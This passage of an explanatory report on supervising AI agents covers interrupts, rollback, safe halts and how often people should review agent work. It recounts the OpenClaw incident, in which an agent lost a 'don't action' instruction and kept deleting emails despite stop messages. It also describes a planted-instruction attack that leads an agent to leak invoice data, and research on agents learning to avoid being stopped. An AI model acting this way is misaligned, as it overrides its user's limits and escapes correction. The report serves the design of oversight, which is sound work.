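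These protections depend on correct descriptions of the tools. When email was in the wrong class, 60% of the messages escaped (last row of the email table). The protections also don't cover tools that bypass the system, which is again a particular problem for agents with shell access.

### How rare is support for rollback?

Few researchers have built ways to undo what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offer any kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information.

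The count of 27 combines three abilities: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider undoing outside effects even rarer, so 27 almost certainly overstates how many works can do it. But their survey focuses on memory and stored state, and may miss systems built mainly for tool calls. It also covers research works rather than products, though Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 12 frameworks and products they surveyed, none of which could reliably prevent duplicate effects.

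One possible explanation is that agents rarely need such support. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. Besides relying on Claude's judgment of each call in isolation, the estimate has several limits:

- **It counts calls, not tasks.** A coding agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls, and an agent that sends one contract contributes only a few. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.
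- **It includes tests.** Anthropic couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from simulated ones, so some of the irreversible calls may have had no real effect.
- **It depends on the definition.** Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable. A hotel booking with a cancellation fee may not count as irreversible, but undoing it still costs money.
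- **It covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.** Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

### Why a small share can carry most of the harm

Even if 0.8% is accurate, it describes how often irreversible actions occur and not how much damage they do. Let q be the share of actions that are irreversible, H the average cost of a mistake in one of them, and h the average cost of a mistake in any other action. If the agent makes mistakes equally often in both groups, then:

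share of harm from irreversible actions = qH ÷ (qH + (1 − q)h)

With q = 0.008, this gives:

| Cost of an irreversible mistake compared with any other (H ÷ h) | Share of total harm |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7% |
| 124 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 89% |
| 10,000 times | 99% |

If an ordinary mistake takes ten minutes to repair, irreversible actions cause most of the harm once the average irreversible mistake does as much harm as losing about 21 hours of work. A mistaken email often does far less harm than that, but a leaked customer database or a large payment to the wrong account can do far more, and a few such cases can account for most of the average.

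The assumption of equal error rates may be wrong. An agent that double-checks payments but not file edits would cause less irreversible harm than the table estimates. If it errs a tenth as often in irreversible actions, the break-even point rises from 124 times to 1,240 times. Anthropic's data don't measure error rates, so they can't show whether such a difference exists.

The calculation also treats h as fixed, but the harm from a recoverable mistake usually grows until somebody notices it. An agent that sets a wrong price in an online shop can correct it in seconds. If the shop has sold 300 items at that price before anyone notices, the owner also has to honor the orders or cancel them.

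## Stopping, pausing and redirecting a running agent

The harm from a mistake can keep growing, so stopping an agent quickly matters even when each effect is recoverable. Whether a stop works depends on which part of the system has to carry it out. In February 2026, an agent kept going after a user typed three commands to stop it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. She had used it on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble. Then she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

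The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost her instruction at that point. It still had the job of tidying the inbox and began moving old emails to the trash. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message she sent the agent afterwards, in which she said she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

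Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026) reports that the agent deleted over 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's apology for trashing or archiving "hundreds of emails". Hundreds seems the most likely figure, although an agent's summary of its own mistake is not a reliable count. The permanent loss may have been much smaller, since archived emails still exist and most mail services keep trashed ones for a while.

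Yue's commands probably failed because of their wording. OpenClaw's harness checks for stop phrases before a message reaches the model. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness had previously recognized only six words besides the command "/stop": "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each had to be the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, so the harness would have passed them on as ordinary chat. This is an inference, because she didn't state which version she was using. But it fits with Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, which reports that commenters told her a plain "stop" would have triggered a built-in command.

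Version 2026.2.24 recognizes more stop phrases, including some in other languages, and accepts punctuation after them, according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists all three commands that Yue typed. The match still has to be exact, so "stop deleting my emails" would go to the model as chat. A looser match could end a run by mistake when a user writes something like "ask the shop to stop the order".

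Yue's approval rule and her stop commands were both text for a model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced them. After the incident, the agent saved her rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. The model is now more likely to have the rule in its context, but it can still fail to follow it. A credential that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have enforced the rule no matter how much of the conversation was lost.

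### How much happens before a stop takes effect

The damage done before a stop takes effect depends on the agent's speed and on three delays:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to deliver the stop)

If an agent deletes two emails a second, and its user takes 25 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 10 to reach a working control, the agent deletes 80 emails in those 40 seconds. About three minutes passed between Yue's first question and her last typed command. At the same assumed speed, an agent would delete about 360 emails in that time, not counting any deleted while she ran to the Mac mini.

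Users usually take longest to notice a problem when they aren't watching the agent. A user who goes to lunch for half an hour comes back to 3,600 deleted emails, and a faster stop button would hardly change that number. Slowing the agent down helps in both cases. If the harness allows one deletion every five seconds, the agent deletes 8 emails instead of 80 during the 40-second delay, and 360 instead of 3,600 during the lunch.

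The formula counts actions, but one action can have many effects. In the logs Zhu and colleagues studied, a typical action plus the model's next step took a little over five seconds, so a coding agent would take only about eight actions in 40 seconds. Any of those actions could be a shell command that loops through and deletes thousands of files without returning to the model. A stop that takes effect between actions would arrive after the loop had finished.

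### Five kinds of interrupt

An interrupt is an outside signal that pauses, stops or redirects an agent during a run. The table orders the main kinds by how much cooperation they need from the agent. A background process is a program that keeps running after the command that started it has returned. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

| Interrupt | Who enforces it | When it takes effect | The action in progress | Background processes and subagents |
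|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Nobody | When the model next reads its context, if it complies | Finishes | Continue unless the agent stops them |
| A pause between actions | The harness | Before the next action | Finishes | Continue unless the harness pauses them too |
| Cancellation of the action | The harness | Usually within moments | Breaks off partway | Often need a separate command |
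| Killing the process | The operating system | Almost at once | Breaks off, and the agent loses unsaved state | Survive if they run separately |
| Withdrawing credentials | The outside service | When the service next checks them | Fails at the next step that needs access | Keep running without access |

A message to a running agent can take longer to arrive than its sender expects. By default, OpenClaw adds it to the active run the next time the harness queries the model. Users can instead queue messages until the run ends, but then a correction arrives too late to affect that run. Another setting makes any new message end the current run and start a new one. This gives the user more control, but even a harmless question such as "how is it going?" would stop the run.

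**A pause** leaves no single action half done. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, a developer can make the harness pause before one tool call or a whole batch. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes how users can interrupt or redirect agents that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The interrupt goes ahead of any queued messages, according to *Managed Agents*, a guide to this service. The session then continues to a "safe boundary" before it goes idle, so the user has to wait for confirmation that it has stopped.

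**Cancellation** interrupts the action in progress, which is what a runaway loop calls for. The framework AgentScope lets a program cancel an agent while the model is generating text or a tool is running. But cancellation can't recall a request that has already left the computer. *Panic Stop*, the manual for the smaller agent project GoClaw, also mentions this limit.

Products differ in what else they cancel. OpenClaw's stop command ends the run, clears queued messages and stops any subagents that the run started. For background processes, users are instructed to ask the agent to kill them, which means relying on the model again just after deciding not to trust it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user has to press a separate shortcut twice within three seconds to kill all background subagents. In Anthropic's hosted service, an interrupt stops every thread of a multi-agent session unless the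 user names one. Stopping everything by default seems better in an emergency, because a person in a hurry may not remember what the agent started an hour ago.

**Killing the process** finally worked for Yue. She killed all the processes on the machine, which is cruder than closing the agent's window but also stops programs the agent left running. Subagents on another company's servers would have kept running. Many servers restart failed programs automatically, so an operator may have to switch that off first, or the agent will restart within seconds.

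**Withdrawing credentials** cuts an agent off from a service, for instance by canceling the key to a mailbox, but leaves the agent running. It works on every copy of the agent that uses that key, though it can take minutes because some keys stay valid until they expire. It has no effect on the agent's access to local files, and it can prevent the agent from repairing what it left unfinished. Its main advantage is that the service can act alone, even when it doesn't know whose agents it is dealing with, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

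### What makes a halt safe

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't define "safe state". A workable definition is that nothing the agent started is still making changes, and whatever it was changing works, either as it did before or as intended after the change.

Suppose an agent is migrating a shop's database to work with new software that needs prices in cents. The old software keeps them in dollars, so the agent multiplies each price by 100. The owner presses stop after the agent has converted 400 of the 1,000 products. The agent halts, but a price of 500 could now mean $500 or $5. The old software would charge a hundred times too much for the first 400 products, and the new software would charge a hundred times too little for the other 600.

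A database transaction would have prevented this, because the database applies either all of the changes or none. If the owner stops the agent at product 400, the database discards the 400 changes and the shop's prices stay in dollars. On a very large table, one long transaction can block other users, so engineers often write the new values to a separate column and leave the old one unchanged until the copy is complete. Stopping halfway then leaves a partly filled column that the shop doesn't use yet.

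Without that preparation, it may be better to stop the agent some time after somebody presses the button. If the agent needs only three more seconds for the remaining 600 products, letting it finish is probably better than killing it. Waiting would have made no sense in Yue's case, because each deletion was complete in itself. Her inbox would have worked normally after a stop at any point, only with fewer emails.

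A harness therefore needs both an immediate stop and a stop at the next safe point. The developer who supplies a tool has to mark its safe points, because the harness can't identify them from outside, where a command that converts prices looks much like one that deletes emails. The "safe boundary" in Anthropic's hosted service is presumably between steps of the agent loop, so stopping there wouldn't guarantee that a database is in a usable state.

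### Resuming after a stop

Whether an agent can resume safely depends on what the harness replays. If the shop's owner tells the agent to continue and it restarts the migration, it will multiply the first 400 prices by 100 a second time.

LangGraph saves the state of a paused run and waits indefinitely for a person's answer. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the run then restarts the current node, a developer-defined block of the workflow, from the top instead of continuing from the line where it paused. If a node reserves stock and then pauses for approval, resuming it reserves the stock again, which is the problem idempotency keys address. LangChain advises developers to put steps with outside effects after the pause or in a separate node.

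Replaying a node can also match an answer to the wrong question. When a node contains several questions, LangGraph matches saved answers to them by position. Suppose a person approves a refund and the node then pauses for approval to close the account. If the code skips the refund question during the replay, LangGraph could treat the saved "yes" as approval to close the account. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder questions.

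The agent also needs to learn what happened while it was stopped. AgentScope leaves the model's context in a consistent state after an interrupt, so a user can continue with a new message straight away, but this doesn't show how far the migration got. If the context contains only a conversion command with no result, the model may run the command again as if it had failed. A good resume message would give the reason for the stop, list what finished and flag anything with an unknown outcome. For the shop, the message could read: "The owner stopped this at 14:05. Products 1 to 400 are in cents. Check product 401 before you continue."

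Some approvals should lapse during the pause. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent takes any action that depends on them. As with effect binding, a changed request needs a new approval. If people approve requests in a separate system, the harness should treat the signal to resume only as a sign that the operator is back, and still look up the decision. AgentScope goes further when a user interrupts an agent that is waiting for confirmation. It discards the pending request, so the agent would have to ask again.

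Standing permissions are harder to handle. If a user stopped the run because the agent misused an "always allow" rule, that rule will permit the same action when the run resumes. It seems sensible to suspend such rules after an emergency stop and keep them after an ordinary pause, though the harness would have to prompt the user to specify which it was.

### Changing course without starting again

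People most often interrupt agents to correct them, and stopping the whole run to make a correction is wasteful. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how much work to undo. When a new instruction arrives, the system looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the instruction and has no exact inverse. It returns the agent's context to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and makes a new plan.

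Suppose an agent has read a traveler's calendar, booked a hotel in Lyon that charges a cancellation fee, and reserved a car there. The traveler then decides to go to Marseille instead. The hotel booking is the first step that conflicts with the new plan, so the system cancels the hotel and the car but keeps what the agent learned from the calendar.

Zhai and colleagues tested this in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. The results were about as good as those from restarting from scratch, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The simulated tools came with correct labels for how reversible each action was. In practice, a wrong label could make the system keep a booking it should cancel.

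A model may handle a correction badly even if the harness delivers it on time. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *InterruptBench*, which measures this on 165 web tasks such as shopping, finding places on a map and managing code projects. The agent begins with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. When it has completed 60% of the actions it would normally take, a message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. The agent needs that message to get the right answer.

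These are the results for added requirements, worked out from the published counts of successful tasks:

| Model | Succeeded without the message | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

All six models used the message, mostly within about ten actions of receiving it. It occasionally did harm, with each model failing one to five tasks that it completed without the message.

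The comparison runs never received the missing requirement, so the failures include tasks that the model couldn't have done even if the request had been complete from the start. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how often an interruption makes an agent fail. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The ranking will probably stay accurate for longer than the numbers, since the stronger models gained most from a correction.

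Zou and colleagues let the agent reach a natural break before the message arrived. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models in the middle of their reasoning, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. They first released the study in October 2025 and used mathematics and programming problems, not agents. The main results come from three fairly small open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of its full length and then did one of three things:

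- **They demanded an answer at once.** Answers generally improved the later the cut came. After an early cut, models often carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer.
- **They asked the model to hurry.** On harder problems, some models gave up reasoning and produced a wrong answer immediately. This accounted for over 90% of the new errors.
- **They changed the problem.** Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model failed to check the new information and work it into its reasoning.

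The shares of errors are for reasoning interrupted 30% of the way through. A short instruction on how to treat the change removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder tests. A harness could easily add such an instruction to every correction it delivers.

The result on hurrying may matter most for stopping an agent. If it carries over to agents, telling one to "wrap up quickly" could lead to a careless last step, just when the work should reach a safe state. A pause followed by a calm request to tidy up may be safer. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to longer interactions, but they didn't test that. Neither study measured whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop.

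### Learning from being stopped

Even a stop that works every time could teach an agent to avoid situations where it gets stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analyzed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward because it is more important. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot loses its reward on those days, so it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

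Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid the off switch or to seek it. They proved that Q-learning, a common learning method, has this property under certain conditions, because it judges each action by the best action available afterwards. Sarsa, a similar method, needs to be modified to have this property, because it judges each action by the one that actually followed, which a person may have forced on the agent.

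Language models don't usually learn during a task, but companies can train them on records of past runs. If every stopped run counts as a failure, training may favor agents that finish before anyone can object. If a stop excuses the agent from a hard task, training may favor agents that get themselves stopped. Leaving stopped runs out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining runs are those in which people noticed no problem, including runs where they missed one.

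## Choosing what people review, and how often

A person can stop a harmful run only after noticing that something is wrong, and in some runs no single action looks wrong. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains instructions an attacker planted. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

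The user allowed the agent to send email and named the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, however carefully they read. To see the harm, they would need to connect the attachment to the rows that went into it several steps earlier and to the restriction in the user's first message.

### Tracking what each file came from

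Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger to show reviewers that connection. It records the agent's tool calls and their effects, and never relies on the agent's own description of them. For each file z, it keeps a set L(z) of the sources that z may derive from. If the agent reads z₁ to zₖ and then writes z′, the new file inherits all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

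The ledger keeps all of the agent's inputs, not just those it appears to have copied, so renaming or reformatting the invoice rows can't hide where they came from.

Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, a monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record has a gap. Without this verdict, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or harm. In the tests, the harness blocked both violations and unknowns.

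This cautious tracking could cause too many false alarms on long runs. When a script reads the whole project folder, the tracking counts every source in the folder as a source of each file the script writes. After a few hundred such steps, nearly every file might count as sensitive. The test runs had at most 15 actions, so they don't show how quickly false alarms would build up.

### How reviewers and the monitor did

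To test the ledger on people, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
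| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, but the ledger linked the relevant ones and stated what they meant together. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the log group. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have added nothing. Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display, although this is where linked evidence should help most.

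In scripted tests with no person involved, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alerts in 120 harmless cases. When the researchers removed its record of earlier steps, it caught 16 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. This is good evidence that checking each action in isolation misses such violations.

When used as a gate, the monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But the monitor depends on a complete record. With parts of the record missing, it caught 64% of cumulative violations, and when it blocked every unknown, only 77% of harmless runs were completed. An agent with shell access could easily create such gaps.

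### Five units of review

A unit of review is what a person judges at one time. The invoice task could use any of these:

| Unit | What the person judges | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Send report.csv to the auditor" | The exact tool, file and recipient | How the action combines with earlier ones | One decision per action |
| Plan | "Read the invoices, add them up, email the totals" | A wrong goal or method, before work starts | What the agent really does | One long decision, plus one per major change |
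| Milestone | The finished report, before it goes out | Whether the work so far is right | Side effects that aren't in the report | A few long decisions |
| Consequence | "The auditor will receive raw invoice rows" | The combined effect of many actions | Effects missing from the record | Tracking software, plus one decision per serious effect |
| Budget | "One outside email and $20 of computing" | How much the agent has used | Any harm within the limit | One decision at the start, and one whenever the agent reaches the limit |

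A consequence review would probably have caught the invoice leak. An action review would have missed it, and so would a plan review, because the plan was fine until the agent read the supplier's note. A milestone review would have caught it if the person had opened the file and remembered the restriction. The email would have been within the budget because it was the first one.

Other failures are easier to catch with other units of review. If an agent misreads the refund policy and would send 400 refunds that each look reasonable, a budget of 20 refunds stops it early. If the user asked for the wrong year's invoices, reviewing the plan is probably the only way to catch the mistake before the agent does the work.

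*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes combining units in this way. Routine work continues while it stays within declared limits, and the program that coordinates the agents can request a review when costs accumulate or behavior looks unusual.

### Plans go stale

People reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they do engage with them, but approving a plan covers only what the agent intended at the time. Wang and colleagues argue that advance authorization can never be complete, because new subgoals appear during the work, outside conditions change and the agent replans.

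Suppose a user approves the plan to add up the invoices, and the agent then finds that 30 of them are in a foreign currency. Looking up the exchange rate is harmless, but uploading the invoices to an online converter would share them with an outside party, even though both serve the same step of the plan. Asking the user to approve every change would again produce too many prompts, so a workable rule might require a new approval only when the revised plan adds an outside recipient, another team's system, a new kind of data or an irreversible step. The harness should detect these additions from the agent's tool calls, since the agent may not detect that it has left the plan.

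A sensible plan can also make people too trusting of the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of people checking the answers of an agent that uses a web browser. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. In one of the studies, 12 people identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks weren't evenly balanced between the two displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

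The researchers then built an improved display around that list and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Twelve other people judged four answers with each display:

| | Ordinary record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

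The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't help them catch any more errors. It seems to have made them faster when they judged correctly, but also more confident in their mistakes. With only 12 participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance. Still, people can like a display and work faster with it without catching more errors, so designers need to measure how many errors people miss.

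### Where errors begin

Despite these weaknesses, early reviews are valuable because errors tend to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces each of 95 failed multi-agent runs to the first error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two data sets, that error came at a median of 18% of the way through the run.

In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so restoring a checkpoint would have repeated it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

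The study also judged which controls could have observed each error and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% |
| A rule that ends stalled runs | 40% |
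| Human review | 33% |

The top result reflects how often the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. This happened in 68 runs, and the agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of them. A milestone review could therefore start with a list of observations that conflict with the agent's conclusions, instead of a summary of its progress.

These percentages rest on a language model's judgments about the runs, which nobody reran with the controls in place. The figure for human review is especially speculative because the runs involved no human overseers. Almost none of the runs changed a shared system, so they also provide little evidence about irreversible harm.

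Developers seem to prefer check-ins at key milestones. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 programmers, most of them very experienced, and 11 wanted such check-ins. In practice, developers often review less closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found them relying on quick glances during a run and a review at the end, which works for small tasks but lets subtle errors through on longer ones.

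*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. For example, a review of the finished invoice report is useful before the email goes out but nearly useless an hour later.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

People who stop approving each action could spend the time on better checks, or they could check less. Anthropic's usage study is the largest source of evidence on which happens. With experience, users went from fully auto-approving about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%.

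Anthropic interprets this as a shift to active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Nobody knows how many of those turns needed an interruption.

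The number of interventions is also a poor measure of how well people supervise, because fewer interventions can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also found that 87% of tool calls on its customers' simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. People are therefore less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to notice.

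Experience with agents may not teach people to find those mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers using a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning wrong code that passed the available checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but self-reported experience with agents made no detectable difference. In 79% of the misses, the programmer rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

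A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect was in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, and the study tested reviews of finished code, not interruptions of a running agent.

The usage data clearly show that people check fewer individual actions, but not whether the supervision replacing those checks prevents more harm. To find out, a company could plant the same fault in sessions of new and experienced users and count how many people in each group stop it in time.

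### How often to review reversible work

If every action in a stretch of work is reversible, the only harm from a late review is lost time, and the best interval between reviews can be calculated. Reviewing too often wastes the reviewer's time, while reviewing too rarely means redoing more work after an error.

Engineers faced the same choice when deciding how often a long computation should save its state. J. W. Young published a formula for this in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. If a save takes time Tₛ and failures come every T_f on average, the best time between saves is √(2 × T_f × Tₛ).

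Suppose a person reviews an agent's work once every n steps. Let c be the time one review takes, p the chance of an error at each step, and w the time it takes to redo a step.

1. Each review takes c, so reviewing costs c/n per step.
2. On average, an error occurs halfway between two reviews, so the agent has to redo about n/2 steps. With p errors per step, this costs p × w × n/2 per step.
3. The total is c/n + pwn/2. It is lowest where its derivative is zero: −c/n² + pw/2 = 0.
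4. Solving for n gives:

n = √(2c / (pw))

With c = 60 seconds, p = 0.005 and w = 10 seconds, n = √(120 / 0.05) = √2,400, or about 49 steps between reviews. This is Young's formula with reviews in place of saves and an average of 2,000 seconds between errors (200 steps at 10 seconds each).

Over 1,000 steps, different intervals would cost:

| Steps between reviews | Review time | Redo time | Total |
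|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 hours | Under a minute | 16.7 hours |
| 10 | 100 minutes | 4 minutes | 104 minutes |
| 49 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 42 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 6.9 hours | 7 hours |

The exact interval matters little, since reviewing at twice or half the frequency the formula gives raises the total by only 25%. The interval depends on the square root of the error rate, so misjudging that rate by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two and raises the total by at most the same 25%.

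In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar law for agents that redo the whole segment after an error, not just the part from the error onward. The factor of 2 then disappears, which shortens the interval in the example to about 35 steps. They tested their law on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with GPT-6 Astra, and it correctly predicted the cheapest of the intervals they tried at each of three prices for a check. A program did the checking without mistakes, so the test doesn't show whether the law holds for human reviewers.

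### What the formula assumes

Reviewers don't find every error. Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of finding an error at each review, close to the rate for silent defects in the programming study, and that the chances are independent. On average, an error then gets through 1.5 reviews before a reviewer finds it, and the agent has to redo 2n steps instead of n/2. The best interval falls from 49 steps to about 24. The system also has to keep older checkpoints, because the error may predate the last one a person approved.

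The formula treats review time as fixed, but longer stretches of work take longer to read. If reading time grows in proportion to the number of steps, it adds the same time per step whatever n is, so only the fixed part of each review affects the best interval. For example, if a person needs 20 seconds to get oriented and 1 second per step after that, n is √(40 / 0.05), or about 28.

A minute of the person's time also counts the same as a minute of the agent's. If the person's time is worth ten times as much, c becomes 600 seconds and n rises to about 155.

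*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's formula remains a good first approximation even when errors don't arrive at a constant rate, as long as they are rare. It works less well when some runs are much less error-prone than others. In *Cadence* (2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues had an automatic monitor inspect a coding agent at different intervals. On tasks the agent had failed on its own, it succeeded 24% of the time when inspected every 3 steps and 14% when inspected every 15. On tasks it had already solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval.

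Their solution is to wait longer after each inspection that finds no serious problem and return to the shortest interval after one that does. With this schedule, the agent solved 76 more of 300 tasks than it did without a monitor. The benefit came from the monitor's advice as well as its timing, but a person could easily follow the same schedule.

The agent may keep working while the person reviews, which is usually fine for reversible work. It takes about six more steps during a 60-second review and may have to redo them.

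The formula doesn't cover irreversible actions because it measures an error by the time needed to redo the work, and no amount of rework can undo the disclosure of a medical record. Setting w to a very large number only pushes n below 1, and even a review after every step would come after the disclosure.

### A schedule for individual steps

Steps often differ in how likely they are to fail, so spacing reviews evenly isn't always best. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate where to put each review. They first watched eight people supervise agents. After noticing a bad result, most went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

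Their model turns this pattern into an expected time. If a person has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the time to finish the task correctly is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × best(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + best(m − 1)]

Here best(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. The program starts at the last step and works backward, choosing the next review that gives the shortest expected time from each possible starting point. Each step can have its own chance of failure, so reviews cluster around the risky ones.

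Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Its intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of people preferred them. The checks shortened completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

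The simulated agents failed on 7% to 12.5% of steps, at least 14 times the rate in the 49-step example. At those rates, if each review took 15 seconds, Young's formula would give an interval of three to seven steps between reviews. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule only with checking at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether their schedule beats evenly spaced reviews.

The model also assumes that people find the error once they look for it, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, they didn't. Like Young's formula, the model minimizes time. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

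### A database migration with 5,000 actions

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database to a new system, and the job takes 5,000 actions. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible held here, there would be 40 of them. The other numbers are invented for illustration:

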